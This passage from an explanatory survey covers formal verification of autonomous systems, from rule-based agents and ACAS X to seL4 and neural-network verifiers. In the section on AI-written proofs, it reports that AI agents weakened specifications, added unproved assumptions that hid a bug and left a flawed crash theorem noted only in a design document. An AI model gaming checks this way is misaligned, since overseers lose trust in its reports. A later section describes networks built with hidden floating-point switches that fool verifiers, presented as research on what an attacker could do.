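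Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the missing deadline. For evidence about the physical robot, they relied on laboratory trials, in which it stopped every time. They also caution that stopping isn't always safe, for example when the robot is next to a hazard.

### Why the agent has to stay small

Fisher told Muehlhauser that high-level rules remain fairly readable as their number grows, even though proofs about them scale badly. He hoped a logical language would let programmers express in 1,000 rules, or even 100, what might take 100,000 nodes in another kind of system.

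Larger satellite systems take longer to check because there are more combinations to cover. The checker is also slow because it executes real code, and in the longest satellite run it checked fewer than four states a second. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) warns that for groups of agents, model checking can become as intractable as achieving substantial coverage by testing. It suggests using proof assistants, programs that help people construct and check proofs, because they allow more general arguments.

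More realistic requirements are harder to verify. In Fisher's example, when someone asks a robot a question, there must be at least an 80% probability that it registers the request and then intends to reply within 30 seconds. This requirement combines belief, intention, time and probability. In 2014 his group could verify agents or probabilities, but was still working on verifying both together.

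If the agent is kept small by leaving planning to other modules, a proof about its choice does not help when every plan it can choose from is dangerous. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends rules for high-level decisions but concedes that collecting the necessary knowledge takes effort and that some problems are hard to express as rules.

### A fault in a car's lane-change software

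Formal methods can find faults in decision software even if it is not written as a belief-desire-intention agent. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019), in *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, examined a module under development at Zenuity, a Swedish company that made driving software. A planner sends the module a request to change lanes to the left or right, and the module manages the stages of the change. An earlier study had found that the car could signal right, check for traffic on the right and then, once the lane was clear, move left.

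Selvaraj and colleagues checked the requirement that a car always changes lane towards the side it has indicated. They used three tools:

- **Supremica** searches networks of state machines. The model had 1,522,117 reachable states, and the tool found a violation in less than a second, with a counterexample 43 events long.
- **TLA+** is a language for describing systems in temporal logic. Its model checker found a violation in a 250-line model and returned a trace of five steps.
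- **SPARK** is a programming language with built-in support for proofs. Its prover reported that several conditions might fail, including the requirement, but could not tell whether the code was wrong or the prover needed more hints.

Checking decision logic is good at finding this kind of fault, because the module could break the requirement even with perfect sensors. SPARK's warning was justified, but only the other tools returned a counterexample, a sequence of events that the developers could investigate.

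Supremica handled its model far faster than Agent Java PathFinder handled the satellite, but it did not check the original MATLAB code. Selvaraj and colleagues had translated that code by hand, and a mistake in translation can hide a real fault or introduce a false one. In *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*, Selvaraj (2022) calls manual modelling expensive, error-prone and intractable for large systems. In follow-up work, he and his colleagues used algorithms to learn a model of the same module, which worked as a demonstration but was difficult to scale up.

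### When a language model makes the decisions

A trained network has no list of beliefs and plans for a checker to inspect, and Selvaraj describes verifying the safety of learning-based algorithms as an open problem. Recent work on large language models mostly checks either the program around the model or the decisions it produces, rather than verifying the model itself.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which the checker treats the language model as a source of arbitrary answers. This is the same technique as the random generator of perceptions, except that the unpredictable part now makes the decisions. The states include the task, the agent's memory and the tools it has used. If the surrounding program blocks access to personal data until a user has logged in, the checker can prove that no answer from the model can bypass the block, but not that the model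 chooses well among the actions the program allows.

*SanDRA* (2025) uses reachability analysis to check a language model's driving decisions before the car carries them out. Engineers can do this without understanding how the language model reached a decision, but they need a sound model of how the car and the surrounding traffic can move.

Checking a plan written in ordinary language is harder, because it first has to be translated into logic. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used language models for the translation. The model turned each plan into a system of states and the plan's goal into a temporal-logic formula, and a conventional model checker then checked whether the plan reached the goal. With GPT-5, this process gave no verdict on 6.9% of plans and was correct on 95.9% of the rest. When GPT-5 judged the plans itself, it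 was correct 99.6% of the time.

The formal method therefore produced more mistakes than the language model did alone. It also produces a model that people can inspect, but Ramani and colleagues found that some of these models passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan meant. Language models have improved since GPT-5 and probably translate more accurately, but the model checker checks only the translation, so it cannot detect when the translation describes a different plan.

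*As You Wish* (2026) describes a method meant to catch such errors in missions for farm robots without a human reviewer. One process produces the mission plan, and a language model separately writes temporal-logic requirements for it. Another language model, which has not seen the earlier work, carries out the verification. This separation makes an error in the plan less likely to reappear in the requirements. It protects less against an ambiguous instruction, which every model may misread in the same way.

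## What can be proved about control laws and the software that runs them?

Once the decision module orders a stop, a control law must bring the car to rest. The law is the rule that turns measured speed and distance into brake pressure. Engineers prove that the law is safe in a model of the car's motion, and they prove separately that the code runs it correctly.

### Sets of states that a system cannot leave

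Safety proofs for control laws usually depend on an invariant. This is a set of states that contains every starting state and no dangerous state, and that the system cannot leave. A system with such a set never reaches a dangerous state, however long it runs.

The obvious candidate for an invariant often fails because the system can leave it. For the car approaching a stop sign, the condition "the car has not passed the sign" holds at the start and excludes the unsafe states, but a car one metre short of the sign at 10 metres per second will violate it about a tenth of a second later, even under full braking. The inequality *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*m* − *x*) works because it also excludes states from which the car cannot stop in time.

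As the stop-sign proof showed, braking keeps the car inside this set. Engineers can check this from the rates of change of speed and position, without solving the equations of motion. This kind of check also works for many motions whose equations have no simple solution.

Differential dynamic logic expresses this argument in a form that a computer can check. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes the logic and its theorem prover, KeYmaera X, which researchers have used on ground robots, railways and aircraft. An engineer writes the controller and the physics as one short program. As Fulton and colleagues explain, α; β runs α and then β, α ∪ β runs either one, ?F continues only if F is true, and α∗ repeats α any number of times. A differential equation describes how the system changes as time passes. The formula [α]P means that P holds after every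 possible run of α.

To prove that a loop is safe, the engineer proposes an invariant and proves three statements: the starting conditions imply it, one pass through the loop preserves it, and it implies safety. For models like the stop-sign car, these statements reduce to arithmetic with real numbers, which an algorithm can settle in principle, though it can be very slow when there are many variables.

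### Safe regions for aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to succeed the collision-avoidance system that airliners have carried for decades. ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed so that they avoid near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. It uses a large table of scores to select its advice. Its designers computed the scores by weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts.

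The table is too large and irregular for a direct proof. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, instead worked out where each piece of advice would be safe, whatever the table contained. Suppose the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate. The lowest path the aircraft can take while obeying the advice is a curve followed by a straight line. The advice is therefore safe if the intruder stays far enough below or to the side of every point on that path.

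For example, two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height, and one pilot responds at once to advice to climb. That aircraft reaches a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and has gained 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. If the aircraft are closing at 1,000 feet per second, the advice is safe only if they are more than about 6,000 feet apart when the pilot receives it.

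*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the resulting theorem in a compact form, where L is the formula for the safe region:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)∗] nocol

The encounter starts inside the safe region for the current advice. On each pass through the loop, the system either issues new advice that passes the test L or leaves the old advice in place. The pilot then chooses any acceleration that the advice allows, and the aircraft move. The theorem is that no near collision ever happens. L is also the invariant used in the proof.

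Jeannin and colleagues described the region in two ways and proved the two versions equivalent. The first refers to every future moment, which suits the proof, and the second is a set of plain inequalities that a computer can check quickly. The formulas had up to 18 variables, and simplifying the arithmetic took most of the work.

### What the comparison with the table showed

An earlier paper from the project, *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015), compared the regions with the table at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. For a pilot who takes three seconds to react, 97.7% of the points were either safe or had no available advice that passed the test. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advice failed the test although different advice would have passed.

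In one of these cases, an aircraft was climbing towards an intruder descending from 1,200 feet above it. If both had carried on, they would have passed each other's altitude with plenty of room. The table advised the pilot not to climb, and levelling off led to a near collision about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced this largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began improving that part of the system. The developers had also found a case of this kind by simulation.

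Most of the 15 billion points were probably not faults. ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later, whereas the first model required each piece of advice to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. When Jeannin and colleagues also accepted advice that a later instruction could correct, the number of failures fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how the pilot was assumed to respond. Even these are not all dangerous, because the regions guarantee safety inside them but an encounter outside them may also end safely.

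The theorem is proved, but the comparison only tested the grid points, not the values that ACAS X interpolates between them. It also assumed perfect knowledge of where both aircraft were, and the model assumed that the intruder flew in a straight line at constant speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) removed that last restriction in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. They proved that the first pilot always has a response that avoids a collision, provided the encounter starts in a safe region and the intruder cannot out-manoeuvre the first aircraft. The second condition is physically necessary because no strategy can escape a sufficiently agile intruder.

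Because the regions are formulas rather than lists of cases, engineers can reuse them to check new versions of the table and neural networks trained to replace it, or as a runtime monitor that rejects unsafe advice in flight.

### A proved operating-system kernel

A correct control law can still fail if another program on the same computer overwrites its data. The kernel, the core of an operating system, is supposed to prevent this by deciding which program may use which memory and devices. An error in the kernel can therefore undermine every program that runs on it.

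The best-known verified kernel is seL4, from the Australian research group Trustworthy Systems. Its developers specified what every request to the kernel should do, then used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the C code never does anything the specification forbids. The proof rules out whole classes of errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

The original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, low-level code specific to one type of processor. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and took 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Trustworthy Systems estimated the whole effort at about 25 person-years, including the kernel's design, documentation and a good deal of new research.

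Proving that a kernel's code is correct does not by itself show that the kernel keeps programs apart. Beckert, Denninger and colleagues (2023) explain in *Formal Verification of Complex Software Systems* that engineers first prove properties close to the code, such as what each function requires and delivers, and then derive such system-level properties from them. For seL4, later proofs showed that a kernel that follows the specification keeps programs apart if engineers configure it correctly.

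The original proof also assumed that the compiler translated the C correctly. Later work removed this assumption for some processors by proving that the machine code matches the C. Users still have to assume that the processor behaves as documented, that the assembly and start-up code are correct, and that devices do not write to memory without the kernel's permission. The proof of correct behaviour does not cover response times, so it cannot show that a brake controller will meet its deadlines.

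### HACMS: verified software on aircraft

In 2012 DARPA, the US defence research agency, started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to test whether verified software could protect vehicles from hackers. Its test aircraft included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start, professional attackers could easily take control.

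Engineers then put seL4 on the helicopter's mission computer and confined less trusted software, including the camera software, to a separate partition. In a later trial, the attackers had six weeks and started with full control of that partition. They could crash it, but they could not break out of it or disturb the flight.

Most of the helicopter's software was still unverified. The engineers had proved a few thousand lines of code and arranged the rest so that its faults would stay contained, which made the approach practical for an existing aircraft. The evidence that it worked on the helicopter comes from a test, though, and six weeks without a break-in do not rule out a later one. Separating the software also does not ensure that the flight controller flies well, and an attacker who feeds false signals to a sensor does not need to cross a partition.

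### Where defects in verified software lie

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that came with machine-checked proofs. Each runs on several computers and keeps their copies of some data consistent when messages go astray or, in some cases, when machines crash. The rules for doing this, known as protocols, are notoriously hard to program correctly.

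The researchers found 16 bugs. They read the code and documentation, listed the proofs' assumptions, and tried to make them fail. One of their tools duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted writes to disk and produced false operating-system errors. When they knew of a bug in one system, or in an unverified system of the same kind, they also checked whether the others had similar bugs.

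| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
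| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study, searched specifically for protocol bugs, and found none in the proved protocols. Users and developers of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the unverified systems were larger and had many more users, but finding none is still good evidence that the proofs worked.

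The bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions. Chapar's proof, for instance, assumed a network that neither lost nor repeated messages, but the program used a type of connection that can do both. The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of everything the proofs depended on, so they are a good place to concentrate testing. The researchers' test kit could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. In a vehicle, the equivalent parts include the code that reads the sensors and the code that sends commands to the brakes.

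The gap in IronFleet's specification was harder to see because the program did carry out each request only once, though the specification did not require it. When the researchers changed seven lines to disable this feature, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. Anyone who relied on the proof for that guarantee would still have been mistaken.

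### How far AI has cut the cost

In 2023, Beckert and colleagues wrote that formal verification had never come into broad industrial use. They also said it was an open question how to extend verification to a complete system, from the kernel up to the applications. Much of the obstacle was the labour required, as the 25 person-years spent on seL4 suggest.

AI systems have quickly become better at writing proofs about software. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, from the developers of F*, a language for writing verified programs, puts the turning point in late 2025, when AI agents became able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, an AI system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from the verification of the seL4 operating system kernel. People had already stated those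 theorems, so the system only had to find the proofs.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) give the fullest account of a complete project in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They verified xv6, a small teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, with AI agents writing the proofs. The work took 102 days, including building the verification framework, and produced about 1.6 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq.

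If both researchers worked on it full time throughout, that is about seven person-months, against 25 person-years for seL4. The comparison is rough because the seL4 figure includes designing and writing the kernel, and because seL4 has proofs that one program cannot leak data to another, which the xv6 project does not yet cover. The newer proof goes further in other respects. It covers the compiled machine code, including the start-up code and assembly, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It also covers several processor cores running at once and power failures.

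One of its theorems is that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a list of permitted errors. The theorem doesn't require any output, so a system that printed nothing would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that running the system is enough to see that it does print.

The project uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in a search program. Developers had missed one of them because they had tested xv6 only on an emulator, which started with a memory setting on, whereas the official processor specification leaves it off. The proof was based on the specification, so it exposed the difference. It also exposed an error in the official model of the processor, which could let one core restore a memory mapping that another had just removed.

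When proofs take less work, verified software is also easier to change. Whenever the researchers modified xv6 and recompiled it, the machine code changed and many proofs broke. An agent could repair them within several hours, but people would be unlikely to do that work after every update.

Security software shows a similar saving. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify encryption and secure-communication programs in SPARK, the language with built-in proof support that Selvaraj and colleagues used on lane-change software. The prover confirmed 49,280 conditions, and supervision cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. For most of the code, though, the proofs established only that it would run without certain errors, such as dividing by zero. Philipp proved the results correct only for selected parts. The prover missed some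 defects, which only tests or human review of the specifications caught.

### Why cheaper proof does not supply the specification

A proof checker cannot check whether a theorem is the one people need, so an agent trying to finish may pick an easier one. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reports that agents tend to weaken what they have to prove, or add unsound assumptions, when this gets the proof accepted. It recommends that human experts take charge of the specification and leave local proof work to the agents.

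Early in their project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich kept specifications and proofs in the same files, and agents changed the specifications to make the proofs easier. Another time, an agent edited the kernel and added an unproved assumption that hid a bug the agent had not noticed. The most serious case was a theorem that files would survive a crash. The theorem assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it did not apply to files a user had saved. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the projects were finished. They then had the theorem corrected.

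Keeping specifications in separate files helped, as did a command that lists every assumption a theorem depends on. People still have to read the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. For the theorem about what appears on the user's screen, these definitions take up 4,627 lines, plus more than 21,000 lines for the processor model. That is far fewer than 1.6 million, but still a lot to check by eye.

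Another way to find a weak specification is to damage the program on purpose, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet. If the proof still passes after someone removes a safeguard, the specification didn't require that safeguard. Agents should make such trials easy to run. But this method cannot reveal a safeguard that is missing from both the program and the specification, because there is nothing to remove.

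For control laws, the specification also contains claims about people and machines. An agent could rework the ACAS X proof for pilots who respond after two seconds or after ten, and a proof checker would confirm both versions. Engineers have to measure pilots' response times to find out which version describes real pilots.

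## What can be proved about a trained neural network on its own?

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed formula. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually passes the sum through a simple function. The most common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Engineers therefore have a complete description of the network, as they do of a rule-based agent. But a network can have millions of weights, and no single weight corresponds to a rule that a person could check.

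A verifier tries to prove that for every input in one set, the network's output falls in another. Testing cannot do this for images, because there are too many to check one by one. A 64-by-64-pixel colour image has 12,288 numbers, and if each may go up by one, go down by one or stay the same, the number of possible images has more than 5,800 digits. The verifier therefore has to cover them all at once.

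### Bounds for a whole set of inputs

Take a tiny network with one input *x*, which lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

The second term is zero when *x* is positive, and the first term is zero when *x* is negative, so *y* equals the absolute value of *x* and never exceeds 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* is at most 1.5.

The simplest method propagates intervals through the formula. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation treats the two neurons as if each had its own *x*. An output of 2 would need *x* to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The interval is therefore an over-approximation, and in a network with many layers, such errors build up from one layer to the next.

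Better methods write each neuron's bounds in terms of *x*. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is never above the straight line (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is never above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines cancels *x* and leaves *y* ≤ 1, which proves the property. The lines are still approximations, since at *x* = 0 each equals ½ while both neurons output 0. In larger networks these gaps rarely cancel so well. α,β-CROWN, the strongest tool described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), computes linear bounds of this kind on a graphics processor and adjusts them to be as tight as possible.

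### Proved, refuted or unresolved

The verifier can also prove the property with plain intervals if it first splits the inputs at zero. For *x* between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so *y* is at most 1. The other half works the same way. The two halves cover every input, so the property holds for all of them.

This method is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the problem and computes a new bound for each piece. It can split the range of an input, as here, or split on a neuron and treat the positive and negative cases separately. Once it has split on every ReLU neuron, the network is linear on each piece, and the verifier can settle each piece exactly. But each split can double the number of pieces. A network with 300 ReLU neurons could need 2³⁰⁰ pieces, a number with 91 digits, so a good verifier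 relies on tight bounds to settle most of them early.

Now suppose the engineer claims that *y* is at most 0.9. The interval bound of 2 does not prove this claim either, but this time the claim is false. Running the network on *x* = 1 gives *y* = 1, so the verifier can refute the claim by returning that input as a counterexample. With the limit of 1.5, a tool that used intervals and never split would also stop at a bound of 2, but it would have no counterexample because none exists, and the property would remain unresolved. An engineer who reads "not verified" in a results table needs to know whether the property was refuted or left unresolved, since only a refutation shows that the network misbehaves.

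A verifier is *sound* if it never proves a false property, and *complete* if it eventually proves every true one. Interval analysis without splitting is sound but incomplete. Branch and bound can be both sound and complete, though a complete verifier still leaves properties unresolved when it runs out of time.

### What the NP-completeness result implies

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a property of this kind. A problem is NP-complete if proposed solutions are quick to check and a fast general method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

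Verification is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let *a*, *b* and *c* each be 0 for false or 1 for true. The clause "*a* or *c* or not *b*" is false only when *b* is 1 and the others are 0, and ReLU(*b* − *a* − *c*) equals 1 in that case and 0 in all others. With one such neuron per clause, their outputs add up to zero only if the input solves the puzzle. More neurons can detect inputs between 0 and 1, so that the property being verified excludes them. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every puzzle of this type quickly.

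The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. It is also much weaker than the undecidability result for hybrid systems, because a complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time. One VNN-COMP benchmark encodes 100 such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, as networks, and four tools solved all of them in 2026.

Checking aircraft networks has become much faster, even though the theorem still holds. ACAS Xu is the version of the aircraft collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and researchers trained 45 small networks to give its turn advice. When Katz and colleagues first checked ten properties of these networks, individual checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check.

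### What verifiers settled in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer, loses 150 for each incorrect one and scores zero for leaving a property unresolved.

The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 checks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Nearly a third of the checks came from one benchmark of very small sentence classifiers, and without it the share of checks settled falls to 91%.

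| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about turn advice | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Everything in a box around a sentence's rewordings gets the same class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | The class stays the same when one pixel value, several or all 150,528 change | 18 of 18 |
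| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The class stays the same under small changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The class stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The class stays the same under small changes to the pixels | 36 of 45 |

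A tool can settle a property by refuting it, so a settled result does not mean the network is safe. The tool refuted 662 of the 1,080 sentence properties, and all 36 of its traffic-sign results are refutations. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, although the most accurate of them recognises 96% of German test signs.

Other benchmarks cover different kinds of property. In one, a network estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part, and the verifier has to show that the estimate stays within an expected range or moves in the right direction when a sensor reading changes. Others concern networks that control a machine, although checking the whole feedback loop is a separate problem. A new file format lets engineers state properties that relate several networks or several runs of one network.

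The difficulty of verifying a network does not depend on its size alone. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, which the competition had already shrunk to two or three layers. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, combine their inputs in more complicated ways than a ReLU network does, which makes tight bounds harder to compute. The benchmark's designers also removed images for which they could easily find a counterexample or a proof, so the tool's 62% success rate applies only to the harder cases.

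Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties. This is weak evidence that the problem is solved, because ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues also warn that the transformer benchmark may not expose unsound tools, since it contains few known counterexamples.

Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers to make proofs easier, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on a whole test set of 10,000 images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. When pixel values could change by up to 2/255 of their range, one network classified 83.5% of the unaltered images correctly, and the verifier proved the correct answer stable for 66.0%. When they could change by up to 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and the answer was proved stable for 35.5%. Training for the larger guarantee had lowered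 ordinary accuracy considerably. Only 5% of all the checks ran out of time, so faster verifiers alone would not close the gap between accuracy and proved stability.

Verifiers are programs and have bugs too. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer in the main track, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, the runner-up, gave no such answers and settled 3,108 checks. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every claim that a property holds, so that users don't have to trust the verifier.

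### Nobody has a formula for a pedestrian

Engineers can write rules for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For example, the network must not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one. An equivalent rule for a car's camera would be that the network must report a pedestrian whenever an image contains one. To prove that, engineers would need a formula that picks out, from all possible grids of pixel values, those that show a pedestrian. They use a trained network because they don't have such a formula.

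Most proofs about perception start from a picture that a person has labelled. They show that the network's label stays the same when each pixel value changes by at most a small amount *ε*. This protects against slight noise and against attackers who alter pixels imperceptibly. If the picture shows a pedestrian, the proof doesn't cover the same pedestrian one step further on, because that changes many pixels by far more than *ε*. The protection also depends on the network labelling the original picture correctly. If it misses the pedestrian there, a verifier may be able to prove that it also misses them in every image within *ε* of it.

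Some benchmarks replace pixel noise with changes that have a physical meaning, but the changes are still tiny. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the camera in an indoor scene moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. A car at 10 metres per second travels a hundredth of a millimetre in a millionth of a second. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the benchmark's 100 checks. One way to describe larger changes is to generate the images from a model of the camera, but that model then needs to be justified too.

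Work on keypoint detection goes further by allowing larger changes to the image and tying the allowed error to the task. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, studied a network that finds 23 marked points on a parked aeroplane. Other software uses the points to calculate the aeroplane's position and orientation relative to the camera.

The verifier had to cover each original picture, up to four altered versions of it, and every blend of these. Each altered version had a person or a vehicle of the kind found at airports pasted in. The network could misplace points as long as the errors, taken together, stayed within limits derived from a tolerance on the aeroplane's position and orientation. An earlier method checked each point separately, so it had to give each one its own small allowance and rejected many harmless combinations of errors.

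The verifier over-approximates the set of outputs the network can produce for all these images, then searches that set for an output outside the limits. The property is proved if the search finds none and unresolved otherwise. Luo and Liu compared the share of pictures for which they could prove the property with the share that passed a test on 100 random blends.

| Tolerance in rotation and position | Earlier method | Joint method | Passed random test |
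|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4 m sideways and vertically, 20 m in depth | 47.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Half of that | 0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| A fifth | 0% | 71.6% | 100% |
| A tenth | 0% | 10.3% | 88.7% |

These figures are for one pasted object that does not overlap the aeroplane. With four altered versions in which the object overlaps it, the joint method proved 51.6% of the pictures robust at the widest tolerance, although every picture passed the random test. The true share of robust pictures lies between the proved share and the tested share. At the strictest tolerance, those two shares are so far apart that the true share could be almost anything.

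This property is closer to what an engineer needs than robustness to pixel noise, but it has gaps. Blending a picture that contains a person with one that doesn't produces a half-transparent person, and the set of blends does not include the same person standing two metres to the left. Luo and Liu also tested only slight changes in brightness, at most 2 steps out of 255. They used a linear approximation to derive the limits on the points from the tolerance, so the proof gives a stronger guarantee about the points than about the aeroplane's calculated position.

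### The network in the proof and the network on the computer

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but computers store numbers with a fixed number of binary digits and round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0. The 64-bit format gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since subtracting first gives 1 even in the 32-bit format. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in different orders, depending on the software and on how many images they process at once.

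Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to build hidden switches into a network that recognises handwritten digits. The switches are added neurons whose output depends on the precision or order of addition. Depending on that output, the network either behaves as before or gives wrong answers. In one setup, the altered network scored 0.11% when a graphics processor handled images one at a time and 98.11% when it handled them ten at a time.

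They then ran eight well-known verifiers on these networks. A verifier that covered every way of running the network should have refused to certify any image. All eight missed both the switch that responds to precision and the best-hidden switch that responds to order. No computer in the study triggered the second of these, but one that added the numbers in a different order could.

Szász and colleagues built their networks to deceive, so their results show what an attacker could do, not how often ordinary networks fail. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a different kind of verifier on both deceptive and ordinary networks. The verifier calculates a number *L* that limits how fast the gap between the network's top two scores can shrink as the input changes. If the gap is larger than *Lε*, no change of size *ε* can alter the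 answer. The verifier came with a formal proof of correctness, but the proof assumed that the network computes with real numbers.

On three ordinarily trained networks, Murray searched for images that would disprove a certificate at the usual values of *ε* and found none. False certificates appeared only for changes of about two millionths or less. He then added a huge constant inside each network and subtracted its effect at the output. Over real numbers this changes almost nothing, and the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, rounding errors swamped some of the scores, and for one network the search disproved 370 certificates, 7.9% of the total. The gap between real and 32-bit arithmetic therefore seems to matter little for ordinarily trained networks and ordinary noise, but it matters a great deal when the weights come from someone the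 engineer has no reason to trust.

Murray's remedy is a verifier that calculates how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within *ε* of the image, and issues a certificate only if the gap is large enough to cover that movement as well. It rejected every certificate that the search had disproved. The share of images both correctly classified and certified fell only slightly for handwritten digits, from 95.40% to 95.31%, but fell from 35.95% to 27.52% for the harder CIFAR-10 photographs.

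Engineers could instead verify the program code that runs the network, since code fixes the precision and the order of operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of network code, none with more than 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of them and an incorrect one on 3%.

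Rounding also affects refutations, because an input can narrowly violate a property in one arithmetic and satisfy it in another. In 2026 the VNN-COMP organisers began checking every counterexample by running the network on one fixed version of the software. If a counterexample violated the property only when they allowed an error of 0.0001, the tool that reported it kept its points, but the result no longer counted as evidence against a tool that had proved the property.

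Szász and colleagues think a sound verifier for real deployments will have to assume a lot about the computer, ideally that it always performs the same operations in the same order. Murray's method assumes standard rounding and does not yet cover special-purpose chips or routines that merge several operations into one. In 16-bit arithmetic, which many such chips use to save time and power, the method certified no images.

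## If every part is verified, is the whole system safe?

Verifying every part of a system does not necessarily show that the whole is safe, as the collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu illustrate. Verifiers have settled all the standard checks on these networks, proving many and refuting some. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that one of the ten rules being checked fails on 34 of the 45 networks. But even if every rule held on every network, that would not show that the system prevents collisions, because each rule concerns a single piece of advice. When a network correctly tells one aircraft to turn, whether that aircraft misses the other still depends on how it turns and on the advice it receives over the following seconds.

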